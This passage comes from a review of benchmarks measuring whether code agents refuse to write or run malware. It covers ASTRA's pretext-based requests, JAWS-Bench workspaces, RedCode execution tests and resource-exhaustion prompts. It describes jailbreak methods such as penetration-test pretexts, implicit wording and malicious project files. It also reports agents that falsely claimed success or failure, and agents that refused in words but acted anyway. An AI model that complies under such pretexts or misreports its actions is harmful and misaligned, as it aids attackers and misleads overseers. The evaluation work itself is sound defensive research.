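Xu and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of more than 70% in their evaluation of security guidance and more than 50% in their evaluation of secure code. They tested anonymised systems that other teams had defended for a tournament. Xu and colleagues do not present these systems as commercial products, although Young and Moody describe them as "hardened production systems".

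The improvement over the researchers' earlier attack system is also uncertain. Against one team's system, the attack success rate for security guidance rose from 22% to over 90% between two rounds of the tournament. But the teams were anonymous, so the researchers matched them across rounds by the wording of their refusals, and the defenders may have changed their systems between rounds.

The project page of PurCL, the Purdue group that released ASTRA, gives results for nine named models from 2024 and 2025:

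| Model | ASR, security guidance | ASR, secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct-8B | 84.21% | 78.29% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B | 79.95% | 63.81% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 78.25% | 73.85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.72% | 72.55% |
| GPT-5 | 68.73% | 56.27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.70% | 62.17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.01% | 50.19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.26% | 48.29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.32% | 65.46% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest ASR for security guidance but the fourth highest for secure code, which is further evidence that the two domains measure different things. The page also breaks the results down by attack technique and type of bug, but some of those groups are tiny. For one type of bug, every model's rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that the group contains only five requests.

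PurCL took these requests from the stage before ASTRA adapts to a model, and adaptation can make a large difference. In a separate experiment on security guidance, when Xu and colleagues left out the step that responds to the model's reasoning, the ASR fell from 98% to 50% for CodeLlama-7B and from 90% to 70% for a model with circuit breaking. A tester who downloads a fixed set of ASTRA requests gets none of that adaptation and probably won't reproduce the tournament results.

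Judge errors also make the secure-code results less reliable. ASTRA uses a small model as the judge so that it can quickly decide whether code is insecure. On code from the deliberative model, only 20% of the judge's warnings were correct, because that model often fixed flaws in ways the judge didn't recognize. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors affected their secure-code tournament results.

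### The 1,995 released requests

The public ASTRA corpus is much smaller than the system that produced it. According to Young and Moody, it has 1,995 requests in two branches, one for creating or modifying malicious payloads and the other for backdoors and remote control. The requests cover 41 families of techniques across nine prohibited domains. All of them seek help with attacks, and nearly all are labeled in the prompt bank as asking for code.

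The published success rates can't serve as baselines for this corpus because the tournament used adapted requests, and PurCL's results for security guidance cover 20 techniques rather than these 41 families. A tester who wants a baseline has to run the 1,995 requests on a chat-only model first.

Most of the requests have a professional pretext. The user claims to need the program for a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system), a compliance audit or security research, and adds concrete technical requirements. This is also the only corpus in the review that includes a written explanation of why each request is harmful.

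The rationales are useful because the requests are hard to judge. Xu and colleagues found that even human annotators had difficulty with obscure attack techniques and references to recent events. With a rationale, a judge can check whether the agent produced the part that makes the program dangerous, rather than something on the same subject. But the rationale can be wrong or exaggerated, and a judge who reads it first may be too ready to see harm. Labelling a sample of the results with and without the rationale would show how much it influences the judge.

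The corpus is also broad. Young and Moody estimate that it has about 300 requests for trojans and backdoors, 180 for ransomware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency, and 150 for phishing. It has about 50 requests on firmware and about 60 each on connected devices and the software supply chain, three areas with little coverage in earlier corpora. These rough counts suggest that ASTRA is a good choice for testing whether an agent's refusals extend beyond the most familiar kinds of malware.

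### Turning text requests into an agent test

Each request in the ASTRA corpus is a single text message, with no project to read and no program to run. Sending the 1,995 requests to a chat-only model gives a chat refusal score, even if the model was designed for programming. The corpus tests an agent only when the tester runs each request in a harness with tools and records what the agent does.

This is easy to arrange because any text request can be given to an agent in an empty workspace, as Saha and colleagues did with the RMCBench requests. Giving the same ASTRA requests to one model with and without tools would provide the direct comparison that the published ASTRA results lack. It would also be larger than Saha and colleagues' comparison. With 1,995 requests instead of 80, the margin of error for a rate near 50% falls from about 11 points to about 2. The 2-point margin assumes that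 the requests are independent, so it is too small if many requests in a family are near copies.

Even in a harness, ASTRA tests only part of what an agent might face. Its requests come without project files, so the harmful purpose has to be in the message. The corpus therefore can't test whether an agent would read a project carefully and refuse because of what it found there. It also can't test whether an agent would complete malware that someone else had started, which is a different task from writing it from scratch.

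The corpus also doesn't include a way to check whether the agent's program works, since a rationale only explains why a program would be harmful. Such a check would be difficult to build for some requests. Young and Moody point out that firmware attacks usually require a copy of the target's software and special equipment for debugging. An agent may therefore seem harmless on such a request because it had nothing to test its program on. For those families, the tester can report whether the agent agreed to work and whether it wrote harmful code, but not whether the code would run.

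### How realistic the professional pretexts are

ASTRA's pretexts are realistic by Xu and colleagues' definition, which requires a request to fit the work that a programming assistant is meant to do. A request to help with a security audit qualifies, while a request to write a story containing malware does not. The definition concerns what a developer might plausibly ask, and the researchers did not derive it from records of how criminals use these systems.

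There is still a good argument for testing requests that use security testing as a pretext. A model can learn to reject strange role-playing scenes without getting better at recognising harmful programs. But it cannot reject every mention of a security test, because many of its legitimate users do that work. Attackers can easily write such a pretext, and the model cannot check it.

Older attack methods are still worth testing alongside ASTRA. Xu and colleagues report that recent defences easily stopped 17 of these methods, most of which relied on unrealistic scenes. But in their own tests, a guardrail that screened both requests and replies stopped only 60% to 76% of the attacks for three of the 17. An agent that does well on ASTRA could still fail against one of those three.

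A corpus based on real cases would help to show which pretexts matter in practice. MCGTest, from 2024, comes closest among the thirteen. It started from 129 examples of malicious code that people had obtained from language models, collected from technical forums and academic databases, and from 395 cases in public code repositories. These cases show what kinds of malware exist, but less about how people persuaded a model to write it. Only the companies that run the models have large records of such conversations. Without those records, an ASR on ASTRA can show that a professional pretext works, but not how often attackers use one.

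The pretexts in ASTRA's requests also make refusals harder to interpret, because a real penetration tester may send almost the same message. A model that refuses both may be rejecting anything that mentions attacks, as the guardrail and circuit-breaking models seemed to do with code. A high refusal rate on ASTRA is therefore reassuring only if the same agent still helps with legitimate security work.

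### Public requests and training data

All thirteen corpora are at least partly public, so a model may have been trained on their requests. The risk is higher for older requests, which newer corpora can also contain. JailbreakBench reuses some from AdvBench, which dates from 2023, and JAWS-Bench reuses requests from RMCBench. ASTRA's requests have been public since August 2025, so later models may have been trained on them too.

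Training on such requests appears to make models refuse more often. Young and Moody report that when MOCHA's creators trained models on a separate part of the corpus, rejection rates rose by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test requests and up to 32.4% on other collections. The models kept their scores on ordinary programming tests. The improvement on other collections suggests that the models learned something general instead of just memorising requests. Even so, a developer who trains on one corpus can expect a better score on that corpus than on unfamiliar requests.

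This experiment used deliberate training, so it does not show that accidental exposure has the same effect. There is also no evidence that any developer trained on the ASTRA corpus to improve its score. But exposure to ASTRA could be more of a problem than usual, because the file pairs each request with an explanation of why it is malicious.

The best check is to write new requests with the same mix of techniques and pretexts, keep them private, and compare the agent's refusal rate on them with its rate on the public corpus. If an agent refuses 90% of the public requests and 60% of the new ones, its public score is probably too high. The gap could also arise because the new requests are harder, and a tester can check this by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the corpus appeared.

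### Access and terms of use

ASTRA is available on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The combined prompt bank is also there, but its creators approve each user by hand and prohibit using it to train systems that generate malware. These restrictions protect the bank's labels better than its requests, because people can still download the ASTRA requests from the original source.

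The terms for other corpora are less straightforward. MOCHA's test requests require approval and are for non-commercial use only, and its creators share the training requests individually. The review lists MOCHA's access as open in one place and restricted in another. Young and Moody found no stated licence for RMCBench, MCGTest, MalwareBench, Scam2Prompt or JAWS-Bench on the pages they checked. They list one licence for CySecBench in the review and another in *Code as a Weapon*. A company should therefore check the terms at the source before using any of these corpora.

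Even when researchers have permission to use the requests, a hosting service may block some of them. When five judge models labelled the prompt bank, one returned an access error for 123 requests, 115 of them from AdvBench, although harmless messages went through. The service hosting that model had apparently blocked the requests before they reached it, even though the researchers wanted only a one-word label. In a refusal test, a script that doesn't separate such errors from refusals could make the model look safer than it is.

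## Setting up the workspace: JAWS-Bench

A refusal test for a code agent needs a workspace as well as a corpus of requests, and the tester has to decide what goes in the workspace. A model that refuses to write a virus in an empty folder may still finish one that somebody else has nearly completed. JAWS-Bench ("Jailbreaks Across WorkSpaces"), by Saha and colleagues, tests this by starting agents with no files, one unfinished malicious file, or a malicious project that is complete except for one function.

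### How the researchers built the workspaces

The empty workspace uses the 80 explicit and 102 implicit requests from RMCBench. To write them, Chen and colleagues collected 392 malware repositories from GitHub, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, and edited the summaries by hand. The agent works in a folder named only with an ID number, so only the message describes the task, and the agent has to write the whole program.

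The one-file workspace also comes from RMCBench, which has 100 completion tasks based on 91 malicious source files. In 80 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues cut a piece out of a file. If the file had several functions, they removed one at random. Otherwise they removed a block of code or the ends of some lines. A comment beside the gap describes what the missing code should do. The gap averages 3.8 lines and never exceeds 17, so nearly all of the malware is already in the file. In the other 20 tasks, the model gets only the opening of the code and a description, and must write the rest.

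To build the many-file workspace, Saha and colleagues gave the 182 requests from the empty workspace to Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice, a model altered by its makers not to refuse, and asked for working projects spread over several files. In each project, they deleted the body of one randomly chosen function from the file with the most functions. They then told the agent only that a file was incomplete and asked it to fill the marked gap.

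They then checked the projects by hand and with two programs, CodeQL, which searches source code for security problems, and VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus products. This left 180 projects. The manual check probably matters most, because CodeQL is mainly for finding flaws in legitimate software, and antivirus products are better at recognising known malware than at judging code a language model has just written.

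The paper's example worm shows what the automatic checks could miss. Its function for spreading to other computers only prints a message, with comments about what a real version might do, so this "malicious project" is partly a sketch. The researchers removed a function that runs another function at regular intervals. An agent that writes the missing function has helped finish a worm, but the code it adds might be no different from a timer in a harmless program.

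### The attacker each workspace stands for

In all three settings, the attacker can write the request and put files in the workspace, but cannot change the model, its tools or the harness. Saha and colleagues match each workspace to a level of attacker skill. A naive attacker can only describe the malware, a capable one can write part of a file, and an expert can write most of a project.

This ranking describes how much the attacker supplies, and the more they supply, the less the agent contributes. Someone who already has all but four lines of a piece of malware needs little help, and could often get the complete file from the GitHub repository it came from. The many-file projects didn't need an expert either, because a freely available model wrote them from a one-sentence request. A successful attack in the empty workspace is therefore the most serious of the three, since it gives a person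 with no programming skill a program they didn't already have.

The other two workspaces are better tests of whether the agent notices that it is working on malware. If an agent reads a project and then completes the malware in it, it has either failed to recognise the malware or recognised it and carried on. Both failures are worth knowing about, even if the attacker gained only a few lines of code.

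### Results by setting and model

For each model and workspace, the table gives the compliance rate, the ASR, and the share of tasks that ended in harmful code that ran without errors when the judge tried it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Empty | One file | Many files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33 / 32 / 19 | 98 / 88 / 7 | 97 / 91 / 44 |
| o1 | 24 / 23 / 10 | 60 / 53 / 4 | 65 / 61 / 17 |
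| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 / 78 / 42 | 97 / 84 / 3 | 93 / 88 / 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51 / 49 / 34 | 98 / 94 / 8 | 89 / 87 / 43 |
| Mistral Large | 77 / 74 / 41 | 57 / 55 / 4 | 75 / 73 / 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 / 70 / 23 | 56 / 53 / 0 | 85 / 45 / 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87 / 78 / 22 | not reported | not reported |
| Mean | 61 / 58 / 27 | 78 / 71 / 4 | 84 / 74 / 31 |

The mean ASR rises from 58% with no files to 71% with one and 74% with many. Saha and colleagues conclude that added code makes agents easier to misuse. GPT-4.1 complied with a third of the requests in the empty workspace and with almost every task in the other two. Part of this increase comes from scoring. In the empty workspace, GPT-4.1 often stopped to ask questions, and the judge counted the missing files as a refusal. The other two workspaces contain code with a marked gap to fill, so there is less to ask about.

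However, only GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed the average, with a higher ASR at each step. Qwen3-235B had its highest ASR with one file. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B had theirs in the empty workspace, and Saha and colleagues attribute their lower ASR in the other workspaces to trouble filling in the missing code rather than greater caution. The one-file and many-file means differ by three points, which is small enough to be chance.

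Saha and colleagues also break the results down by type of malware. The ASR ranges from 44% for programs that exploit vulnerabilities to 69% for spyware, and adware has the highest rate of working code, at 56%. The adware percentages are consistent with only 18 runs and the phishing percentages with 15, so the ranking is weak evidence of differences between types. The percentages for all eight types are consistent with run counts divisible by three, which suggests that the breakdown covers only three of the seven models.

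### Recalculating the averages

The published means for the three workspaces are not quite comparable. The mean for the empty workspace covers seven models, while the other two means cover six because Llama-3-8B has no results in those workspaces. Llama-3-8B had the highest ASR in the empty workspace, so including it makes the rise from the empty workspace to the others look smaller. Without it, the empty-workspace mean is 54.3%.

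The totals for the empty workspace also give explicit and implicit requests equal weight, although there are 80 explicit requests and 102 implicit ones. GPT-4.1 produced harmful output for 12 explicit requests and 50 implicit ones, or 62 of 182 (34.1%). Its published total of 32.0% is the midpoint between its rates for the two types. Equal weighting lowers the totals for all seven models because each produced harmful output at a higher rate for implicit requests.

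If every request counts once and the same six models are used throughout, the mean ASR is 56% in the empty workspace, 71% with one file and 74% with many. The corresponding rates of working code are 29%, 4% and 31%. The effects of the two adjustments nearly cancel out, so the overall pattern stays the same.

The many-file results have a smaller inconsistency. The percentages for Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large fit only a set of 182 projects, while those for the other four models fit 180. Presumably the researchers removed two projects and didn't rerun or rescore those two models. The removal would change any of the two models' rates by less than one percentage point.

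Other errors matter more to anyone quoting a single model's results. In one version of the paper, the text gives o1's ASR across the three workspaces as 49%, 94% and 87%, but those are Qwen3-235B's results. The correct figures for o1 are 23%, 53% and 61%. A reader who relied on the text would think that o1, which had the lowest ASR in the empty workspace, was among the easiest models to misuse once it had files. For Llama-3.1-70B, the paper reports that 61.25% of explicit requests led to harmful code without syntax errors, but only 60% led to harmful code at all. Each stage of the scoring should include only outputs that passed the one before, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

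### Why almost nothing ran in the one-file workspace

Agents produced harmful output for 71% of the one-file tasks but working harmful code for only 4%, so about 6% of the harmful outputs ran. The same ratio was 47% in the empty workspace and 42% in the many-file one. Refusal doesn't explain the lower rate, because the agents had already agreed to help and changed the file.

In about half of the one-file runs, the agent tried at least one edit that failed, but only about 11% of the runs ended with the failure unresolved. Saha and colleagues also mention missing imports, programs with no starting point and partial edits that left the code inconsistent.

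Unresolved edits can make an agent look more cautious than it is. The judge is instructed to count a file that still contains the gap marker as a refusal. On average, 22% of the one-file runs counted as refusals, so failed edits could account for up to half of them. If Llama-3.1-70B has a compliance rate of 56%, a tester can't conclude that it refused the other 44%. The tester could check the logs to see whether it declined or tried to edit the file and failed.

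But if only 11% of runs ended with a failed edit, something else must have stopped most of the programs from running. The original files are a likely cause. Saha and colleagues print one that needs Windows and refers to a component by a name that disappeared with Python 2, which lost support in 2020. Their judge ran programs in containers that apparently didn't use Windows, since it failed one program from the empty workspace for calling a Windows command. A file like the printed one would fail there however well the agent filled the gap.

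The many-file projects were less likely to depend on obsolete software, because a recent language model wrote them with instructions to make them ready to run. The rise from 4% to 31% may therefore be due more to the age and origin of the code than to the number of files. A tester could check this by running the complete original files before removing anything. If only 10% of them work in the judge's container, an agent that gets 4% working is doing fairly well.

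In the one-file workspace, the compliance rate and the ASR are the useful figures for a refusal test. The rate of working code there is too low, for too many reasons unrelated to refusal, to be a good basis for comparing models.

### Requests that don't name their purpose

In the empty workspace, all seven models had a higher ASR on implicit requests than on explicit ones. Saha and colleagues report the largest relative increase for o1, from 18.75% on explicit requests to 64.71% on implicit ones. The 64.71% figure can't be right, because elsewhere in the paper o1 complied with only 29.41% of the implicit requests, and an agent can't succeed at more attacks than it agrees to. Another table gives o1's ASR on implicit requests as 26.47%, which also fits its published overall ASR of 22.61%. Its ASR was therefore about 1.4 times as high on implicit requests as on explicit ones, not 3.45 times.

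The two groups of requests also differ in more than wording. Chen and colleagues sorted their 182 requests by whether they contained one of 83 malicious keywords, so the implicit requests are not rewritten versions of the explicit ones, and some may simply be less harmful. One implicit request that Saha and colleagues print describes something that ordinary software updaters do. The judge still counted the resulting program as harmful because it was instructed to assume that every request was malicious. In some of the successes on implicit requests, an honest developer may therefore have wanted the same answer.

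Separating the two types of request also changes what the results from the other workspaces seem to show. The next table gives the ASR for the six models with results in all three workspaces.

| Model | Empty, explicit | Empty, implicit | One file | Many files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 49% | 88% | 91% |
| o1 | 19% | 26% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26% | 72% | 94% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 92% | 84% | 88% |
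| Mistral Large | 58% | 91% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 80% | 53% | 45% |
| Mean | 40% | 68% | 71% | 74% |

The mean for implicit requests is already 68% with no files, and it is only about six points higher with a malicious project. Much of the apparent effect of adding files therefore comes from comparing implicit tasks with a mixture that includes 80 explicit requests.

Three of the six models were above that mean and three were below it. GPT-4.1, o1 and Qwen3-235B, which refused most often in the empty workspace, had a much higher ASR with files, even when only implicit requests are compared. The other three had already complied with nearly all the implicit requests, so their ASR could rise very little, and the gap-filling task added new ways to fail. The best evidence that files weaken refusal therefore comes from the three more cautious models.

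The wording of requests also affects the comparison between chat and agent. In an appendix table in one version of the paper, the mean ASR on implicit requests was 75% in chat and, with o1's figure corrected, 71% as an agent. Only Qwen3-235B and Llama-3-8B had a higher ASR as agents. The rise that Saha and colleagues found when they turned models into agents therefore seems limited to explicit requests, which name the malware. On those requests, the mean compliance rate in the same table rose from 38% to 47%, so the rise in ASR involved fewer refusals as well as more complete programs.

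### The same requests in other harnesses

Saha and colleagues also ran the empty-workspace requests in SWE-Agent and Codex. GPT-4.1 produced harmful output nearly as often in SWE-Agent as in OpenHands, for about 57 of the 182 requests (31%) compared with 62 (34%).

The effect of wording differed greatly between harnesses. GPT-4.1's ASR was 34 points higher on implicit requests than on explicit ones in OpenHands, but only slightly higher in SWE-Agent. Testing only in OpenHands would therefore suggest that removing a few keywords triples the risk. One run per request can't show how stable either pattern is, but the results are a good reason to test in the harness that people will use.

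The harness totals are harder to compare because they are calculated differently. The SWE-Agent and Codex totals count every request once, while the OpenHands total is again the midpoint of two rates. Codex also ran a different model.

### What changes along with the files

The three workspaces differ in more than the number of files. In the empty workspace, the agent writes a program from a description. In the one-file workspace, it usually adds a few lines to real malware, and in the many-file workspace, it writes a function for a project that another model produced. If an agent refuses less often in the one-file workspace than in the empty one, the reason may be the existing file or the smaller task.

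The scoring also changes in the two workspaces with files, where the judge counts any completed gap as harmful because it finishes malicious code. This rule is defensible, but a timer that is harmless on its own counts the same when added to a worm as a complete virus written in the empty workspace.

The one-file tasks differ most from the others in where their material comes from. Their files come from popular GitHub repositories, with at least 200 stars each, so the models may have seen the complete versions in training. A model could then fill a gap from memory without working out what the program does. The many-file projects are new, and each began as one of the requests used in the empty workspace, so the empty and many-file results are the better pair to compare. Matching the researchers' data request by request would show how often an agent refused to write a program but helped finish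 a project based on the same request.

Saha and colleagues describe the many-file workspace as the stealthiest because it spreads the malicious purpose over several files and removes most keywords. That description fits the request, which mentions nothing harmful, but the files can be explicit. In the printed example, the file names and comments openly describe a worm and the infection of other files. The model that wrote the projects was instructed to comment every file and function, so many of the other projects are probably just as explicit.

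An agent that completes such a project may never have opened the other files, in which case it needs to inspect the project before editing it. It may also have read the comments and continued anyway, in which case it needs to treat the content of files as a reason to refuse. The ASR is the same in both cases, but the log of the run records which files the agent opened.

### Requesting the same function in all three workspaces

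To isolate the effect of the files, a tester could ask for the same function in every workspace. The many-file projects are a convenient starting point. For each one, the tester would request the missing function in three ways:

- in an empty workspace, with a description of what the function should do
- in a workspace that holds only the file with the gap
- in the complete project

The description, the judge's rule and the harness would stay the same. The agent would then write roughly the same amount of code each time, and only the surrounding files would change.

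The tester could run each version twice, once with a request that names the malware and once with a request that doesn't. With 180 functions, this makes 1,080 runs per model. These runs would show whether files still weaken refusal when the request is explicit. JAWS-Bench can't show this because its requests for the many-file workspace are never explicit.

Because each function appears in every workspace, the tester can compare results function by function instead of comparing averages. Suppose an agent refuses 50 functions in the empty workspace and 26 in the complete project. The totals differ by 24, but the individual results might show that it refused 30 only in the empty workspace, 6 only in the project and 20 in both. In the 30 cases, the files may have weakened a refusal. In the 6, the agent may have found something in the files that the request didn't reveal, and refusing for that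 reason is what a careful agent should do. Averages would not show those 6 cases.

Some functions, like the timer in the worm, will be harmless on their own. An agent does nothing wrong by writing one in an empty workspace from a description that doesn't mention the worm. Before the test, several people should therefore label each function as harmful by itself or harmful only in its project. The agent should write the second kind in an empty workspace but refuse once the project files are added. JAWS-Bench requests the removed functions only inside their projects, so it can't test whether an agent makes this distinction.

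### What JAWS-Bench adds to a chat test

A chat test can include malicious code in the message, as RMCBench does, but the model then sees all of it. In the many-file workspace, the agent receives a bland request and has to find the reason to refuse in the files. GPT-4.1 had the second-lowest ASR of the seven models in the empty workspace, so a tester who used only text requests would have ranked it among the safest, but it had the highest ASR of the six models in the many-file workspace.

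The projects are small, however. The two that Saha and colleagues show have three files each, all devoted to the malware. A company's repository may have thousands of files, and an attacker could hide one harmful function among them. An agent might miss it far more easily, so the many-file results may underestimate the problem in large projects.

The restricted network also limits what the tests can show. Much malware has to contact another machine, so a program may fail in the container and work outside it. The agent can't look up information that might help it finish a program or recognize that the program is malicious.

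Each JAWS-Bench task is a single request followed by at most 100 automatic rounds. Real users can also answer questions, object to a refusal, or do legitimate work with the agent before asking for something harmful. The benchmark includes none of these interactions, so it cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to notice a malicious request after hours of work on a project.

JAWS-Bench's results are also getting old. No study appears to have rerun the benchmark on models from 2026. Young and Moody's May 2026 review describes it but adds no new measurements. The review also gives the original size of 464 tasks, including 182 multi-file projects, while the current version has 462 tasks. A tester who cites the benchmark should therefore say which version they used, and treat the published rates as describing seven older models rather than as a baseline for a new one.

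A tester can set up JAWS-Bench's empty and one-file workspaces without the original release, because their tasks come from RMCBench. The many-file projects exist only in the researchers' own set, and asking a model to write new ones would produce different projects. Results on a rebuilt set would be useful for comparing current agents with each other, but not with the 2025 figures.

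## Testing whether an agent will run harmful code

Most of the tests so far ask an agent to write malware for use on other people's machines. A code agent can also do harm on the machine where it runs. It may have permission to delete files, stop programs, change settings or send data to a server, and a user can ask for any of these without asking for malware.

Testing whether an agent will run harmful code requires different evidence from testing whether it will write it. An agent that writes malware leaves a file that a judge can read at any time. If an agent deletes a company's backups, the harm is a change to the machine. The agent's closing message may describe that change correctly, but the tester has to check the machine to be sure.

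### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would help a user attack a code interpreter, the tool that runs the code a model writes. A judge model read each reply and decided whether the model had complied. The models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests, which covered five kinds of abuse. These rates measure how often the models complied, not how much damage they would have done, because a program that wipes the disk on one machine may lack the permission to do so on another.

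An agent can also be wrong about what it did. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which GPT-3.5 sent a file of password data to a test server. The server returned an error, but the agent reported success. The data may still have leaked, because the transfer log shows that 482 bytes went out. To find out, the tester would have to check what the server received. In another run, an agent claimed that a download address didn't work, but the address was valid and the agent had apparently never tried it.

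Tests that check only a model's text can also miss harm when the model refuses in words but acts anyway, as Ba, Li and Li (2026) warn in *CIBER*.

### How RedCode checks what happened

RedCode was an early attempt to solve this problem. It has 4,050 requests to execute something risky and 160 requests to write malware. The execution requests cover 25 types of risk, from deleting system files to running a program with weak encryption. Guo and colleagues took 12 types from earlier tests of agents and 13 from a public list of common software weaknesses.

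For each of the 25 types, the researchers wrote a Python program by hand, had language models produce variants, and kept 30 that worked. GPT-4 then wrote a short summary and a step-by-step description of each program. Together, the programs, summaries and descriptions made 2,250 Python requests. The researchers repeated the process for 20 of the types in Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system, which added 1,800 requests.

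Each request ran in its own container, a disposable, isolated environment. The researchers set up the containers with the files, running programs, websites and servers that the requests mentioned. When the agent stopped, a script checked the outcome. If the request was to delete a file, the script checked whether the file still existed. If the request was to read a file, which changes nothing on the machine, the script searched the agent's output for text from the file. The script then labelled the run as a rejection, an execution failure or a successful attack.

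The order of these checks is a weakness, because the scripts search for phrases such as "I apologize" before they check the state of the machine. An agent that apologises and then deletes the file counts as having refused. An agent that apologises for a mistake in its own code may also count as having refused.

The scripts also count some blocked commands as refusals. OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the three harnesses, has built-in rules against certain commands, and Guo and colleagues treat the resulting permission errors as rejections. They found this harness safer than the other two, ReAct and CodeAct, and attribute this to the built-in rules.

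ReAct agents generally rejected more requests than CodeAct agents. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because ReAct makes the model reason before it acts. But ReAct's instructions also list "reject" as one of four possible actions, and the experiments with MOSAIC suggest such an option can matter a great deal.

The tests covered 17 different models, all from 2024 or earlier. The paper's count is 19 because it includes each combination of model and harness, and two CodeLlama models ran in both ReAct and CodeAct.

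### Dangerous commands and faulty programs

The agents rejected requests to tamper with the operating system or its files more often than requests to run faulty programs. They were most likely to reject a request to add a destructive shortcut to the user's command-line settings, and least likely to reject a program that generated encryption keys from predictable numbers. Guo and colleagues consider the low rejection rate for faulty code a serious risk because the flaws could end up in real systems.

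RedCode's test of whether agents run risky code is weak evidence about refusal. Nine of its 25 risk types, which account for 1,350 of its 4,050 requests, involve faulty code. Running such a program in a container usually does no harm, and a developer may ask for it to find the fault. The best response is often to run the program and point out the flaw, but RedCode would count that as a successful attack. A tester who wants to measure refusal should report the requests involving system files and commands separately.

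Even some of those requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks an agent to delete a system file from their own computer may be making a mistake, not attacking anyone. A careful agent might ask for confirmation first, but RedCode's scripts would label that as an execution failure. A request meant to test refusal should make clear that the action would harm somebody else or that the user has no right to do it.

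### Requests in code and in ordinary language

Guo and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to attack with requests in ordinary language than with code. The results for GPT-3.5 in ReAct on the Python tasks show that this is only partly true. The last column is 100% minus the other two rates.

| Form of the request | Rejected | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.6% |
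| Code with a persuasive introduction | 33.6% | 64.5% | 1.9% |
| Short summary | 10.0% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step description | 5.3% | 88.4% | 6.3% |

The agent rejected short summaries about half as often as code, but it carried out fewer of them. With a summary, it had to write the program itself, and about a fifth of the runs failed. Summaries therefore look more dangerous than code if the tester counts refusals, but less dangerous if the count is of successful attacks. Step-by-step descriptions looked more dangerous on both measures.

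The persuasive introduction, meant to make the agent comply, made it reject more requests. Safety instructions also increased rejections, but mainly when the request contained code. The most effective instructions raised the rejection rate from 19% to 36% for code, but only from 5% to 11% for step-by-step descriptions. With those instructions, 83% of the requests that used step-by-step descriptions still succeeded.

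Single words in a request can also affect whether an agent refuses it. Guo and colleagues asked an agent in OpenCodeInterpreter to collect content from harmful websites. It rejected 23% of the requests when the web addresses contained words such as "dangerous", but only 0.8% when the researchers replaced those words with random characters. The websites' content was the same, so the agent had been reacting mostly to the address. The attack success rate rose only from 52.5% to 59.2%, because many of the runs that no longer ended in rejection failed instead.

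### The same models as malware writers

RedCode also compares chat models with agents, using 160 requests to write malware. Each request gives the first line of a function and describes what the function should do. Nine models answered the requests directly and then as agents that could test and revise their code.

| Model | Refusal rate without an agent | Refusal rate as an agent |
|---|---|---|
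| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% |

All nine models refused less often as agents, and the mean refusal rate fell from 43% to 30%. GPT-3.5 accounts for half of that fall. Without it, the mean falls by only seven points, from 37% to 30%.

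The consistent direction of these results supports those from JAWS-Bench, but these agents were under unusual pressure to comply. After each attempt, the agent saw the judge's score and comments, and it could revise its answer up to five times. The judge gave refusals zero out of five, so a model that refused saw a failing score and had another chance to comply. Running the agents again without the judge's feedback would show how much of the fall in refusals was due to the tools.

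The agents also wrote complete malware more often. DeepSeekCoder's share of correct programs, for example, rose from 49% to 79%, while its refusal rate fell by only ten points. This fits the earlier suspicion that agents have a higher ASR partly because they finish more programs.

### Overloading a hosted interpreter

Some companies run code interpreters on their own servers, where a user's program could use up processor time, memory or disk space. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) tested seven commercial models with 1,260 requests for such programs. Sixty "direct" requests only describe the heavy task. The other 1,200 "indirect" requests pair each of 60 tasks with each of 20 innocent-sounding introductions, such as a claim that the user is tuning a system to handle more work.

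| Model | Refused | Asked for details | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 0.6% | 70.2% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 26.7% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 18.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |

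In the remaining runs, the model suggested a safer alternative or wrote code that was wrong or too simple. The o4-mini model refused most often but also completed by far the most requests. It rarely asked questions, and its programs usually worked.

Chua concludes that indirect requests substantially weaken the models' defences, but the evidence for this is poor. GPT-4.1 refused only six requests (0.5%). Even if all six were direct, it refused only a tenth of the direct requests, so it had little resistance to weaken. Chua also reports that direct requests led to more completed tasks (25% compared with 16%) and fewer timeouts (6.7% compared with 29.3%). Those figures match the totals for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, so they don't describe the models in general.

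The direct requests may not sound malicious. The one that Chua prints asks for a repetitive calculation lasting up to two and a half minutes and gives no harmful purpose, so it is closer to an implicit request than an explicit one.

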